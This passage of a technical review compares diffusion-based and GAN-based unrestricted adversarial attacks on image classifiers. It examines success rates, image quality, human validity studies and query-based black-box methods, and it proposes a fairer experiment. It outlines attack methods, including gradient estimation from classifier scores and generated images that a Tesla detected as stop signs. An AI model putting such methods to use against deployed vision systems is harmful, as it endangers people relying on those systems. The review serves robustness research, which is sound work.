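Training on images from scratch gave some resistance to every attack, including kinds the classifier had not been trained on. But its accuracy on ordinary images was more than 33 points below the 94.7% that the same architecture reaches after ordinary training. The table also leaves out the most obvious test, the retrained classifiers' resistance to AdvDiffuser itself.

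Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 AdvDiff images of each handwritten digit, which raised its accuracy under the AdvDiff attack from 7.9% to about 32%. Its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%. Training on PGD images instead raised accuracy against AdvDiff only to 13.5%.

The AdvDiff paper attributes the limited gain from adversarial training to the endless supply of random starting noise, from which AdvDiff can always make new images. A GAN has an endless supply of latent vectors too, yet in Poursaeed's experiments, training a digit classifier on images from Song's GAN-based attack raised its accuracy on such images to 84.5%. This is some evidence, though not strong, that AdvDiff is harder to train against, perhaps because it can alter an image in many more ways. The two studies used different classifiers and training procedures, and neither retrained the same classifier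 on both kinds of image.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly compare diffusion attacks with each other. *ScoreAdv* (2025) criticises GANs for instability and poor images, but its main tables contain no GAN attack. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute classifier, ScoreAdv's images fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average. The rate was 49.7% for AdvDiff and 45.6% for both AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack.

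Those figures don't agree with the earlier ones. In *ScoreAdv*, AdvDiff's images transfer to Inception v3 47.2% of the time, more than three times the 14.9% that Dai and colleagues measured for the targeted version. The new figure is closer to their untargeted result of 42.7%, so the two papers may have run different versions of the attack. That doesn't explain why AdvDiffuser's rate also more than doubled, from 20.0% to 43.3%. Comparing *ScoreAdv*'s figure for AdvDiff with the older one for U-BigGAN (35.3%) would reverse the original result.

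Pan and colleagues (2026) compared their inversion attack, IDATA, with two pixel attacks, two recolouring attacks and four diffusion attacks. With an MLP-Mixer as the substitute, the DiffPure defence cut IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points. It cut the other diffusion attacks' rates by 12.4 to 15.8 points and one of the pixel attacks' by 52.4. Diffusion edits therefore survive this defence much better than pixel perturbations, but the comparison again included no GAN attack.

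FID scores can't be compared directly between papers either. Pan and colleagues' unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8, and IDATA's edits of them score between 59.8 and 64.3. AdvDiff's lower score of 16.2 was computed on different images with a different reference set, so it doesn't mean that AdvDiff's images look better than photographs.

Low distances don't reliably predict what people notice. Fazlija and colleagues collected more than 34,000 ratings of real and edited ImageNet photographs from 346 people. People could tell edited photographs from unaltered ones for all three diffusion attacks and all three colour attacks tested. The study covered only edits, so it doesn't compare diffusion with GANs at making images from scratch.

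In the newest work, the closest thing to a GAN baseline is a GAN attack with the GAN removed. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks a classifier by querying its output probabilities and adjusting a partly noised photograph between denoising steps. Across eleven classifiers, the best unguided version of this attack reduced average accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6 and at most 720 queries per image. The strongest attack that relied on a substitute classifier reduced average accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

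They also ran Na and colleagues' label-only search, designed for StyleGAN2, on Stable Diffusion. With 720 queries, it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 39.4%, while their own method reduced it to 10.3% on the same diffusion model. The older search gets less information from each query, and the classifier labelled many of its images correctly again once they were rounded to ordinary 8-bit colour values. Changing the search and its feedback while keeping the same generator made a difference of 29 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps between GAN and diffusion attacks in Dai and colleagues' tables.

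## Do the generated images still show the class they were asked to show?

Attack success rates usually compare the classifier's output with the requested class, not with a human label. Dai and colleagues count any image that AdvDiff generates for class $y$ as adversarial if $f(x) \neq y$, and the formal definition in *ScoreAdv* requires only that $f(x)$ equal the attack class $y_a$. If the generator draws a cabbage instead of a mushroom and the classifier correctly labels it "cabbage", the image still counts as adversarial under the AdvDiff definition, and also under the *ScoreAdv* definition if cabbage was the attack class. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks by success rate, transferability, number of queries, perplexity (a measure for text) and ability to evade defences. An attack could score well on all of these even if none of its images showed the requested class.

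### How a generator's mistakes become successes

In the earlier example, a generator draws the wrong class in 100 of 10,000 images. If all 100 invalid images count as successes and the classifier also misreads 4% of the 9,900 valid images, it makes 396 real errors, so about 20% of the apparent successes are invalid. With the same generator, a more robust classifier that misreads only 0.5% of the valid images makes about 50 real errors, and the invalid share rises to 67%.

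In general, if the generator draws the wrong class with probability $q$ and the classifier misreads valid images with probability $e$, the invalid share is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e}.$$

This happens without any attack, as Dunn and colleagues' baseline of ordinary GAN digits showed.

An attack changes both probabilities. Suppose an attack raises $q$ from 1% to 8% and raises the robust classifier's error rate on valid images from 0.5% to 2%. Then 81% of the apparent successes are invalid, up from 67% before the attack. If another attack also raises $q$ to 8% but makes the classifier misread 90% of the valid images, only 9% of the apparent successes are invalid. The share of wrong labels therefore depends on whether the attack mostly finds the classifier's mistakes or the generator's.

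A single attempt would succeed about 10% of the time in the bad case and 91% in the good one. If the attacker keeps trying new starting points until the classifier disagrees with the request, the success rate approaches 100% in both cases, but the invalid shares are still 81% and 9%. Song's search and AdvDiff both allow several attempts, so a success rate near 100% may only mean that the attacker had enough attempts.

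### What people saw

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues describe a small study of handwritten digits. They showed 20 people five images of each digit from AdvDiff and five from Song's GAN attack, and asked them to identify the flipped-label images. Participants flagged a flipped label in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN attack and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff.

If those rates held for all of each attack's successful images, AdvDiff's lead against the PGD-trained LeNet would grow from 9 points to 34, with success rates of about 80% and 46%.

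But the study is too small to support such precise figures. The 1,000 judgements cover only 50 images per attack, and one badly drawn digit can account for 20 of those judgements. Dai and colleagues don't say which classifier the images were meant to fool, how they chose the images, or whether participants knew which attack had produced each one. They also didn't include unattacked digits, which would have shown how often people flag an ordinary GAN or diffusion image when told to look for flipped labels.

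The GAN attack also did much worse in this study than in Song and colleagues' own tests, where crowd workers saw the requested digit in 85% to 89% of the successful attacks. Dai and colleagues may have used a weaker GAN or different settings, and finding flipped labels is a different task from naming the digit. Diffusion still did better by a wide margin, but some of that margin may come from running the GAN attack poorly.

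Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) ran a better-designed study for *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*. Their diffusion attack, ScoreAG, estimates the finished image at each denoising step, runs the target classifier on the estimate, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the noisy image. To edit a photograph, it adds a term that pulls the estimate towards the original. The researchers hired 60 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to label 200 small images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Participants could also answer "Other / I don't know", and saw the adversarial images before the ordinary ones.

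| Images (50 of each) | Classifier gives the intended class | Majority of people give the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs edited by the attack | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated by a successful attack | 0% | 70% |

The attack preserved the class much better when it started from a photograph. Kollovieh and colleagues conclude that making valid adversarial images from scratch is harder.

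The whole drop from 94% to 70% could have occurred without the attack spoiling any images, because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only images that fooled the classifier. Suppose the generator's error rate stayed at 6% during the attack and the classifier misread 15% of the valid images. Out of 1,000 images, 60 would be invalid and 141 would be real successes, so people would confirm 70% of the 201 apparent successes. If the classifier misread more than 15% of the valid images, the attack must have made the generator less reliable. The 70% figure is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because each group had only 50 images.

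The study used the weakest of the four nonzero guidance strengths that Kollovieh and colleagues tried for generating images from scratch. Stronger guidance could raise or lower the validity rate. More of the valid images would fool the classifier, which reduces the selection effect, but more of the generated images could also show the attack class. Image quality clearly declined at the strongest setting.

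Kollovieh and colleagues argue that human studies should be standard for unrestricted attacks, and note that none of the papers that introduced the unrestricted attacks they compared with included one. Fazlija and colleagues' larger study covers only edits, and the human studies for ScoreAG and AdvDiff don't include images from ImageNet, the dataset used to measure most of the recent success rates. ImageNet is also harder to label. Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because high-resolution datasets contain many classes that only experts can tell apart.

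### A contest with human judges

Before the first diffusion attacks, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a stricter procedure, a contest with only two classes, birds and bicycles. Defenders would submit classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. To qualify, a classifier would have to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs and get all of those answers right. Attackers could inspect the whole model and submit any image, up to ten a day per team. A single confident mistake would break the defence. Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days.

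At least three judges would separately answer whether each submitted image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. The image counted only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. Choosing "definitely" also meant that the judge was confident no other judge would guess the opposite. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Toys and paintings didn't qualify, but photorealistic renderings did, so a convincing generated image could have counted. Defenders who found an image ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which could ask more judges or decide for itself.

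These rules avoid the base-rate problem because flipped-label images don't count, however many the generator produces, and one confirmed image is enough to win. But a single win shows only that a defence can fail, not how often an attack works. To compare attacks, researchers would need to apply the same checks to a random sample of each attack's successes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, judges couldn't rule out every other class one by one, but they could at least rule out the one the classifier reported.

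The full contest seems never to have started. The organisers began with a warm-up in which defences faced three fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that shifted or rotated the picture. All three started from labelled photographs, so the warm-up didn't test newly generated images. Brown and colleagues showed that a defence could stop both pixel attacks just by adding random noise and hiding the classifier's confidence.

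Chongli Qin and colleagues claimed in April 2020 to have solved the warm-up, according to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The organisers were checking the claim and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* lists the last change to the project's code as 17 September 2020, which suggests the work stopped before anyone competed.

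### Why robust classifiers make flipped labels more likely

A robust classifier raises the share of invalid images even if the generator doesn't change, and its gradient can also make the generator produce images of the attack class more often.

Guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradient can produce an image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class but doesn't show it, as in Shen, Jiang and colleagues' "indigo bird" test. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) suggest in *NatADiff* that this happens because natural images often have adversarial images very close to them. The diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images, while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest image it would assign to the chosen class. The result can be a natural-looking image with a faint pattern that is enough for the classifier to assign it to that class.

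In an example from Collins and colleagues, guidance of the kind AdvDiff uses changed the picture so little that they describe the result as a perturbation-based adversarial image. Such a small change preserves the label but makes the attack less distinct from perturbation attacks.

Adversarial training removes many of these nearby errors. The gradient then more often has to add features that people associate with the attack class to change the robust classifier's answer. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* uses this property to help a diffusion model generate the requested class. Collins and colleagues regard training on noisy images, which is how guidance classifiers are usually prepared, as a form of adversarial training too. An attacker who aims the same kind of gradient at the wrong class may simply get an image of that class.

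Human labels are therefore most needed for success rates against robust classifiers. AdvDiff's 92.4% success rate against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is harder to interpret than its 99.8% against the ordinary ResNet-50. Many of the images could still show the requested class, since adversarial training is imperfect and mainly covers small perturbations. But Dai and colleagues report no human labels for either set of ImageNet images.

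An attack can also visibly change an image without changing its class. In one example from Kollovieh and colleagues, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier then labelled the image a hammerhead. Colour values changed by up to 188 out of 255, far beyond the usual limit of 8, but the main animal was still a tiger shark. Errors like this show that a classifier relies on the surroundings, which errors caused by a faint pattern can't show.

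### Adding part of the wrong class on purpose

NatADiff aims for visible changes of this kind. Collins and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary photographs often fool classifiers because of misleading context or features from another class. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the ocean may fail on a shark lying on sand. To imitate such errors, NatADiff asks the diffusion model for a mixture. Let $e_\varnothing$ be the noise prediction without a prompt, $e_y$ the prediction for the requested class, and $e_{\text{both}}$ the prediction for a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The attack uses

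$$\hat e = e_\varnothing + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,(e_y - e_\varnothing) + \mu\,\rho\,(e_{\text{both}} - e_\varnothing),$$

where $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the two prompts and $\mu$ controls the mixture. At $\mu = 0$, only the requested class remains. Collins and colleagues use $\mu = 0.2$, because larger values sometimes put the attack class itself in the picture.

The attack then adds the target classifier's gradient, using a method meant to avoid faint patterns. It estimates the finished image, makes several transformed copies and averages the classifier's outputs over them. A faint pattern that works on one copy often fails on another, so the averaged gradient mostly adds visible features of the attack class. This makes an ordinary classifier's gradient act more like a robust one's, with the same risk that the image will no longer show the requested class. At some steps, the attack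 also adds noise back and denoises again so that the diffusion model can repair the image.

Collins and colleagues tested NatADiff with Stable Diffusion on ImageNet classes. They made images to fool a ResNet-50, then tested them on eight other classifiers. When the attack class was chosen at random, NatADiff's images fooled those classifiers 52% of the time on average, compared with 31% for AdvDiff's guidance on the same diffusion model. When the attack class was the one whose name was closest in meaning to the requested class, the rates were 64% and 39%.

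These rates probably include many of Stable Diffusion's own mismatches. Collins and colleagues also used AdvDiff's guidance to make images targeting a large vision transformer, again with random attack classes. The other eight classifiers, which differ widely in design, each assigned 32% to 36% of the images to a class other than the one requested. How well an attack transfers usually depends on how similar the two networks are, so such uniform rates suggest a common cause. The prompt contained only a class name, and ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If Stable Diffusion generates the wrong one, every good classifier will assign the image to a class other than the one requested.

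The main results include error rates for photographs, which average 5.7%, but not for unattacked images from Stable Diffusion. If the error rate on unattacked images is about 30%, most of the apparent transfer from AdvDiff's guidance does not come from the attack. NatADiff's rates are clearly higher, so its mixture must have some effect, but the extra successes could be either real errors or images that show the attack class.

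NatADiff's highest average success rate, 73.2% over all nine classifiers, came from images made against the vision transformer with random attack classes. Those images had an FID of 88.0, compared with 53.9 when the attack class was similar to the requested one. Collins and colleagues found artefacts in the images and concluded that these artefacts had inflated the success rate.

### When is a mixed image a fair test?

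An image of a yellowish burger is a fair test if people still see a burger and no banana. A classifier that labels it "banana" has relied too much on colour. But if the image shows a burger next to a banana, "banana" correctly describes part of it, and the problem may be that only one answer is allowed. The image could still test whether a classifier identifies the main object, if people agree on which object that is.

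The judges' two questions from the bird-or-bicycle contest would separate these cases. The yellowish burger would pass, with "definitely yes" for burger and "definitely no" for banana. The picture with both foods would fail because it also shows a banana. It would pass if judges were asked only whether the requested class is present.

The same check would be useful for AdvDiff, since Dai and colleagues describe its images as including features of the attack class. The check matters more when the mixture is deliberate, because the prompt specifies both classes.

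It is harder to judge which class an image shows when the requested class and the attack class are similar. If the request is for a Norfolk terrier and the attack class is a Norwich terrier, the mixed prompt could produce either breed or something in between, and most people couldn't say which. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that choosing similar classes can lead to subtle confusions between dog breeds, and suggest letting users pick a less similar class from a ranked list. Similar classes gave NatADiff its best transfer against the ResNet-50, but without expert labels, we can't tell whether a classifier that labels an image "Norwich terrier" is wrong.

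## Was image quality the reason, and would a modern GAN do as well?

Image quality, as measured by FID, can't be the whole reason diffusion replaced GANs, because GANs had caught up before the switch. StyleGAN-XL (Sauer et al., 2022) scored 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, while Dhariwal and Nichol's earlier guided diffusion model scored 4.59 (lower is better). Diffusion attacks took over in 2023, but researchers kept comparing them with BigGAN and older GANs. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) attributes the switch to better images and more stable training.

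### What a ready-made diffusion model offers

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues stress that diffusion attacks need no retraining. This is an advantage over AT-GAN and Dunn's attack, which retrain a generator, but not over Song's search, which leaves its GAN unchanged. The bigger difference is the range of images that ready-made models can generate. A typical StyleGAN makes one kind of picture, such as faces or bedrooms. BigGAN covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and Stable Diffusion accepts any text prompt.

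Diffusion models also exist for unusual kinds of data. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* attacks networks that label every point in a laser scan of a street. It uses a frozen, pretrained model that turns a map of labels into a scan, and adds the gradient of the network under attack during sampling. Only a rounding step in the decoder had to be adapted, because it blocks gradients.

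Diffusion models also make photographs easier to edit, because DDIM inversion needs no separately trained inverter. *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion's attention maps to confine an attack to the main object, and changes the prompt partway through. With a photograph of a lorikeet, prompting for a lorikeet first and a similar bird later fooled the classifier without deforming the lorikeet. Prompting for the similar bird throughout deformed it, and prompting for a lorikeet throughout failed to fool the classifier. Against a ResNet-50, ObjectAdv had a success rate of 99.2% and an FID of 26.8, compared with 96.3% and 62.6 for DiffAttack. Some of the improvement in FID comes simply from leaving the background unchanged.

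Text prompts can even replace the attack algorithm. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for images of an object without the features people recognise it by. Object detectors still detected the object 88% of the time, while 93% of the people in a user study didn't notice it. When the researchers printed such images and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, the car detected 73% of them as stop signs. The attack needs no gradients or queries to the target, only an image generator that follows unusual instructions.

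### Changing the word and keeping the noise

A text-to-image model first converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A text encoder then combines the embeddings into the signal that steers denoising. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, attack by adjusting the embedding of the class word alone. Write $e$ for the original embedding of, say, "cat", $\hat e$ for the altered one, $E$ for the text encoder with the other words held fixed, and $G$ for the whole sampler. The attack solves

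$$\min_{\hat e}\; L\big(f(G(z; E(\hat e))),\, y_a\big) + \lambda\, R(\hat e, e).$$

The loss $L$ falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attack class $y_a$, and $R$ penalises the embedding's distance from the original word. The starting noise $z$ doesn't change. Lin, Zhang and colleagues found that they could often set $\lambda = 0$, because the embedding couldn't move far in only 20 gradient steps.

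Their test avoids several problems of the larger studies. They started with 100 random ImageNet classes, dropped those in which a ResNet-50 misclassified more than 10% of unattacked images, and picked ten that people can easily recognise, such as broccoli and forklift. For each class they chose 20 starting points whose images the classifier labelled correctly. They counted an attack as a success only if, at some step, the classifier mislabelled an image that they themselves still judged to show the requested class. They ran the same test on other variables and on BigGAN, for which they used Song's loss.

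| Generator | What the search changes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Starting noise | 10 |
| Stable Diffusion | Output of the text encoder | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion | Embedding of the class word | 43.5 |
| BigGAN | Latent vector | 14 |

When the search changes the random input, as Song's does, it succeeds in 14% of attempts on the GAN and 10% on the diffusion model. With 200 attempts on each, that difference could easily be chance, but the results show no advantage for diffusion. The choice of what to change had a much larger effect, more than quadrupling the success rate on the same diffusion model.

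Lin, Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients degrade as they pass back through 20 denoising steps to the starting noise. Some of BigGAN's failed images barely changed, and others turned into nonsense. The nonsense images support Dai and colleagues' complaint about GANs. But BigGAN also converts its class label into a vector, and a fair comparison with SD-NAE would search over that vector while keeping the latent vector fixed. The study doesn't include this test. The researchers also judged their own images and used a reduced version of Stable Diffusion that makes pictures 128 pixels wide.

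### Better control on one generator

VENOM keeps AdvDiff's guidance between denoising steps and adds two controls. The first is momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average:

$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient towards the attack class and $\beta = 0.5$. The other is a switch. Guidance stops once the classifier reports the attack class and resumes if later denoising undoes the effect. If two full attempts fail, guidance stays on. The switch did most of the work on image quality, cutting FID from 36.1 to 15.1 by itself.

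Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser on the Stable Diffusion model that VENOM and SD-NAE use, so all four attacks share a generator. The team measured FID against unattacked images from that model.

| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| VENOM | 99.2 | 14.5 |
| AdvDiff | 98.8 | 34.3 |
| SD-NAE | 55.2 | 27.8 |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4 | 21.3 |

*VENOM* reports a baseline for these numbers that most attack papers leave out, the classifier's error rate on unattacked images. Words such as "drake" and "black widow" are ambiguous to Stable Diffusion, so the researchers kept only 466 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. ResNet-50 still misclassified 28% of the unattacked images, and without the filter it misclassified 60%. AdvDiffuser's 31.4% is barely above the error rate with no attack. Dai and colleagues had measured 95.4% for AdvDiffuser on another diffusion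 model, so results from a rebuilt attack can be a poor guide to the original.

Text-to-image models have broad coverage, but they can confuse the two meanings of "drake". A class-conditional GAN avoids this because it receives a class number instead of a word. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues say that nearly half the images from SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser were invalid, and they attribute the other attacks' better transfer to invalid images. They conclude that only the success rate against the attacked classifier is reliable, although invalid images can inflate that figure too.

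In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to fix both the attack and the measurement. They start from the vagueness of instructions. One phrase fits many pictures, leaves out details such as the background, and has unclear limits.

The InSUR attack deals with the variety of possible pictures by looking ahead at each denoising step. It takes up to four coarse steps to produce a rough version of the finished image, runs the classifier on that, and uses the gradient to adjust the current noisy image. It also generates an unattacked image from the same point and limits how far the two runs may drift apart. It applies the prompt mainly to the middle of the picture to leave more freedom in the background.

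With a vision transformer as the substitute classifier, looking four steps ahead raised average success from 43.3% to 60.1%, and the images stayed slightly closer to their unattacked counterparts. This supports the theoretical objection to running a clean-image classifier on a noisy image. A GAN attack avoids that problem because it takes its gradients from finished images, and looking ahead recovers some of this advantage.

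For the measurement, Hu and colleagues use the unattacked counterpart as a control. An attack counts only if the classifier labels the counterpart correctly and the attacked image wrongly, which removes most cases where the model misunderstood the word. They also group similar classes with WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that calling a great white shark a tiger shark no longer counts. Using a ResNet-50 as the substitute, they report these average success rates:

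| Attack | Original ImageNet labels (%) | Grouped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InSUR | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| VENOM | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| AdvDiff | 4.9 | 1.8 |

AdvDiff's success rate is close to zero here, although its images fooled an Inception network 60.7% of the time in *VENOM*. Different baselines explain part of the gap, and different implementations probably explain much of the rest. The control is informative when the two images are nearly alike, as InSUR's are (an average LPIPS distance of 0.03). SD-NAE's pairs differ much more (0.46), so the adversarial image could show something else, and the control doesn't replace human labels.

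Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a text-to-3D model and filmed the resulting objects as they rotated. Looking ahead raised the attack's success rate from 45.1% to 92.2%. But the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the unattacked objects, so both rates apply only to a small, easily recognised subset.

### Attacks that see only scores or decisions

An attacker without the classifier's gradient can estimate it. In their 2026 attack, Chen, Cheng and colleagues invert a photograph over the last 5 of 20 denoising steps. Before the first of these steps and after each one, they add small random changes $u_k$ to the compressed grid $x$, decode the results, and read the classifier's probabilities. Their most effective version estimates the gradient as

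$$\hat g = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)}{q\,\eta}\; u_k,$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of the likeliest wrong class and $\eta$ is the size of the change. Random directions that help the attack get positive weights, and those that hurt it get negative ones. At 120 queries per round, six rounds make up the limit of 720.

They then also attack through the prompt. One version adds guidance towards the name of the classifier's second choice. This lowered average accuracy across eleven classifiers from 12.1% to 6.1%, but FID rose from 59.6 to 67.4, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that features of the wrong class can appear. Another version searches for a small change to the prompt's embedding. With half the queries for the image itself, it lowered accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID by only 0.7. Changing the prompt without changing the grid is a weak attack. The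 first version left a ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy, and the second left it at 67.9%.

The unguided attack also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers to 9.6%, because it queries each classifier directly and doesn't depend on transfer.

The attack in Wang and Cullina's *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) needs only one bit of feedback per query, which is whether it has succeeded. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph and tries up to 50 noise patterns. For each pattern, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture in one pass, and the attacker checks whether the label has changed. The method keeps the first pattern that works, moves it slightly towards the original photograph, and finishes the denoising. If denoising restores the correct label, the method repeats these steps on the new picture with less noise. Wang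 and Cullina report high success, with fewer visible artefacts than pixel attacks produce at similar query counts. In their examples, one pixel attack left obvious speckle after 1,000 queries and needed about 20,000 to remove most of it.

A GAN's small latent space could help in query attacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that changing one number of the grid at a time barely worked, leaving average accuracy at 70.8% after 720 queries. Estimating a gradient over a GAN's 64 or 128 latent numbers should take far fewer queries than over Stable Diffusion's 16,384, if the GAN can make a suitable image.

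### Modern GANs and one-pass generators

The belief that GANs are hard to train has weakened. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, blame old loss functions and outdated network designs. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, so the generator can push all its images just past one boundary and ignore whole categories of real image. Their model, R3GAN, has the discriminator compare each generated image with a real one:

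$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[h\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big], \qquad h(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t}).$$

Here $D$ outputs a score that can be any real number. Training the discriminator raises this score for real images and lowers it for generated ones. Two penalties, one at real images and one at generated images, also keep the discriminator from becoming too steep.

On an artificial dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, this loss covered all 1,000, while the ordinary loss with both penalties covered 693. Without the penalty at generated images, training broke down with either loss. Huang and colleagues prove that training converges once it is close to the solution, but they don't prove that it converges from every starting point. On faces at 256 pixels, R3GAN's FID was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for a StyleGAN2 of the same size. On ImageNet, its FID was 2.09 at the lower resolution of 64 pixels.

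Other researchers have built one-pass generators that borrow from both families. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that trains against a discriminator but is also pushed to learn one fixed mapping from noise to image, which makes training much more stable. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) introduces W-Flow, which learns from scratch without a diffusion model as teacher. The table shows the best scores on ImageNet at 256 pixels.

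| Generator | Year | Trained against a discriminator | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | Yes | 1 | 6.95 |
| Guided diffusion | 2021 | No | 250 | 4.59 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | Yes | 1 | 2.30 |
| GigaGAN | 2023 | Yes | 1 | 3.45 |
| Adversarial flow | 2025 | Yes | 1 | 1.94 |
| W-Flow | 2026 | No | 1 | 1.29 |

Image generators no longer need many steps to score well. W-Flow takes one pass and scores better than most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reports another one-pass generator with a lower (better) FID than two strong multi-step models, LightningDiT and RAE+DiT.

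A low FID doesn't always mean realistic images, though. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) describes generators that match real images in the features of one trained network. These generators can score better than real data on a metric based on those features while their images still look fake. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses networks trained on ImageNet, so its FID may overstate its image quality for a similar reason.

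Diffusion models have become more like GANs. SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, needs one to four steps, and its developers trained it partly against a discriminator. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) starts from a pretrained multi-step model and produces a generator that uses at most four steps, since using more doesn't improve FID. Training alternates between the generator and a second network, much as in a GAN. *Representation Distribution Matching*, however, needed no discriminator to turn the four-step text-to-image model FLUX.2 [klein] into a one-step model, and the model's score for following prompts rose from 0.794 to 0.826.

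These models lack some of what made diffusion attractive to attackers. A four-step sampler has only three half-finished images to alter, and a one-step sampler has none. *SoFlow* (2025) also builds classifier-free guidance into training, so generation takes a single network evaluation and an attacker has no separate guidance to adjust. Attackers can still alter the starting noise or the prompt, and doing so takes less time and memory. SD-NAE needs about 22 gigabytes of memory and a minute per image, and Lin, Zhang and colleagues recommend SD-Turbo to reduce both. But a one-step attack that searches over the noise would be close to Song's 2018 GAN attack with a text prompt added.

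No published unrestricted attack seems to use StyleGAN-XL, GigaGAN, R3GAN or the new one-pass generators. It is therefore unknown whether a modern GAN would do as well as a diffusion model, and the poor results of attacks on SAGAN and BigGAN are not enough to tell.

### The experiment that would separate generator from method

A fair test would use a GAN and a diffusion model that generate the same ImageNet classes at the same resolution and have about the same FID without an attack. Because FID can mislead, people would also need to judge the two models' unattacked images equally realistic and equally likely to show the requested class. Otherwise, the comparison would also count faults the generators had before the attack, as Dai and colleagues' comparison of BigGAN with latent diffusion did.

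The test would then use the same classifier and, as far as possible, the same attacks for both generators. One attack would search over the random input, and another over the numbers that represent the class. A third, possible only with the diffusion model, would add guidance between denoising steps. If diffusion did better only with the third attack, its advantage would come from access to half-finished images, whereas an advantage with all three would come from something about the generator itself.

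Each attack would get the same computing time per attempt. For every attacked image, the researchers would also generate one from the same random input without the attack. The LiDAR study does this with a deterministic sampler, so any difference between the paired scans comes from the guidance. People who don't know which generator made an image would judge whether it clearly shows the requested class and whether it shows the class the classifier reported. The main result would be the share of all attempts, including failed ones, that produce a valid image the classifier gets wrong. Telling a true rate of 80% from one of 90% would take about 200 attempts for each combination of attack and generator.

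The term "GAN" also covers two properties, training against a discriminator and generating an image in one pass. The arguments for diffusion mostly concern the number of passes. The two properties can be separated, since Lin, Yang and colleagues trained adversarial flow models with one, two and four passes, all against a discriminator.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment. *VENOM* and Hu and colleagues' study cover half of it by holding the generator fixed and varying the attack. The other half needs a fixed attack and matched generators. SD-NAE's comparison of 10% with 14% comes closest, but it didn't match the generators' quality, and its judges knew where the images came from.
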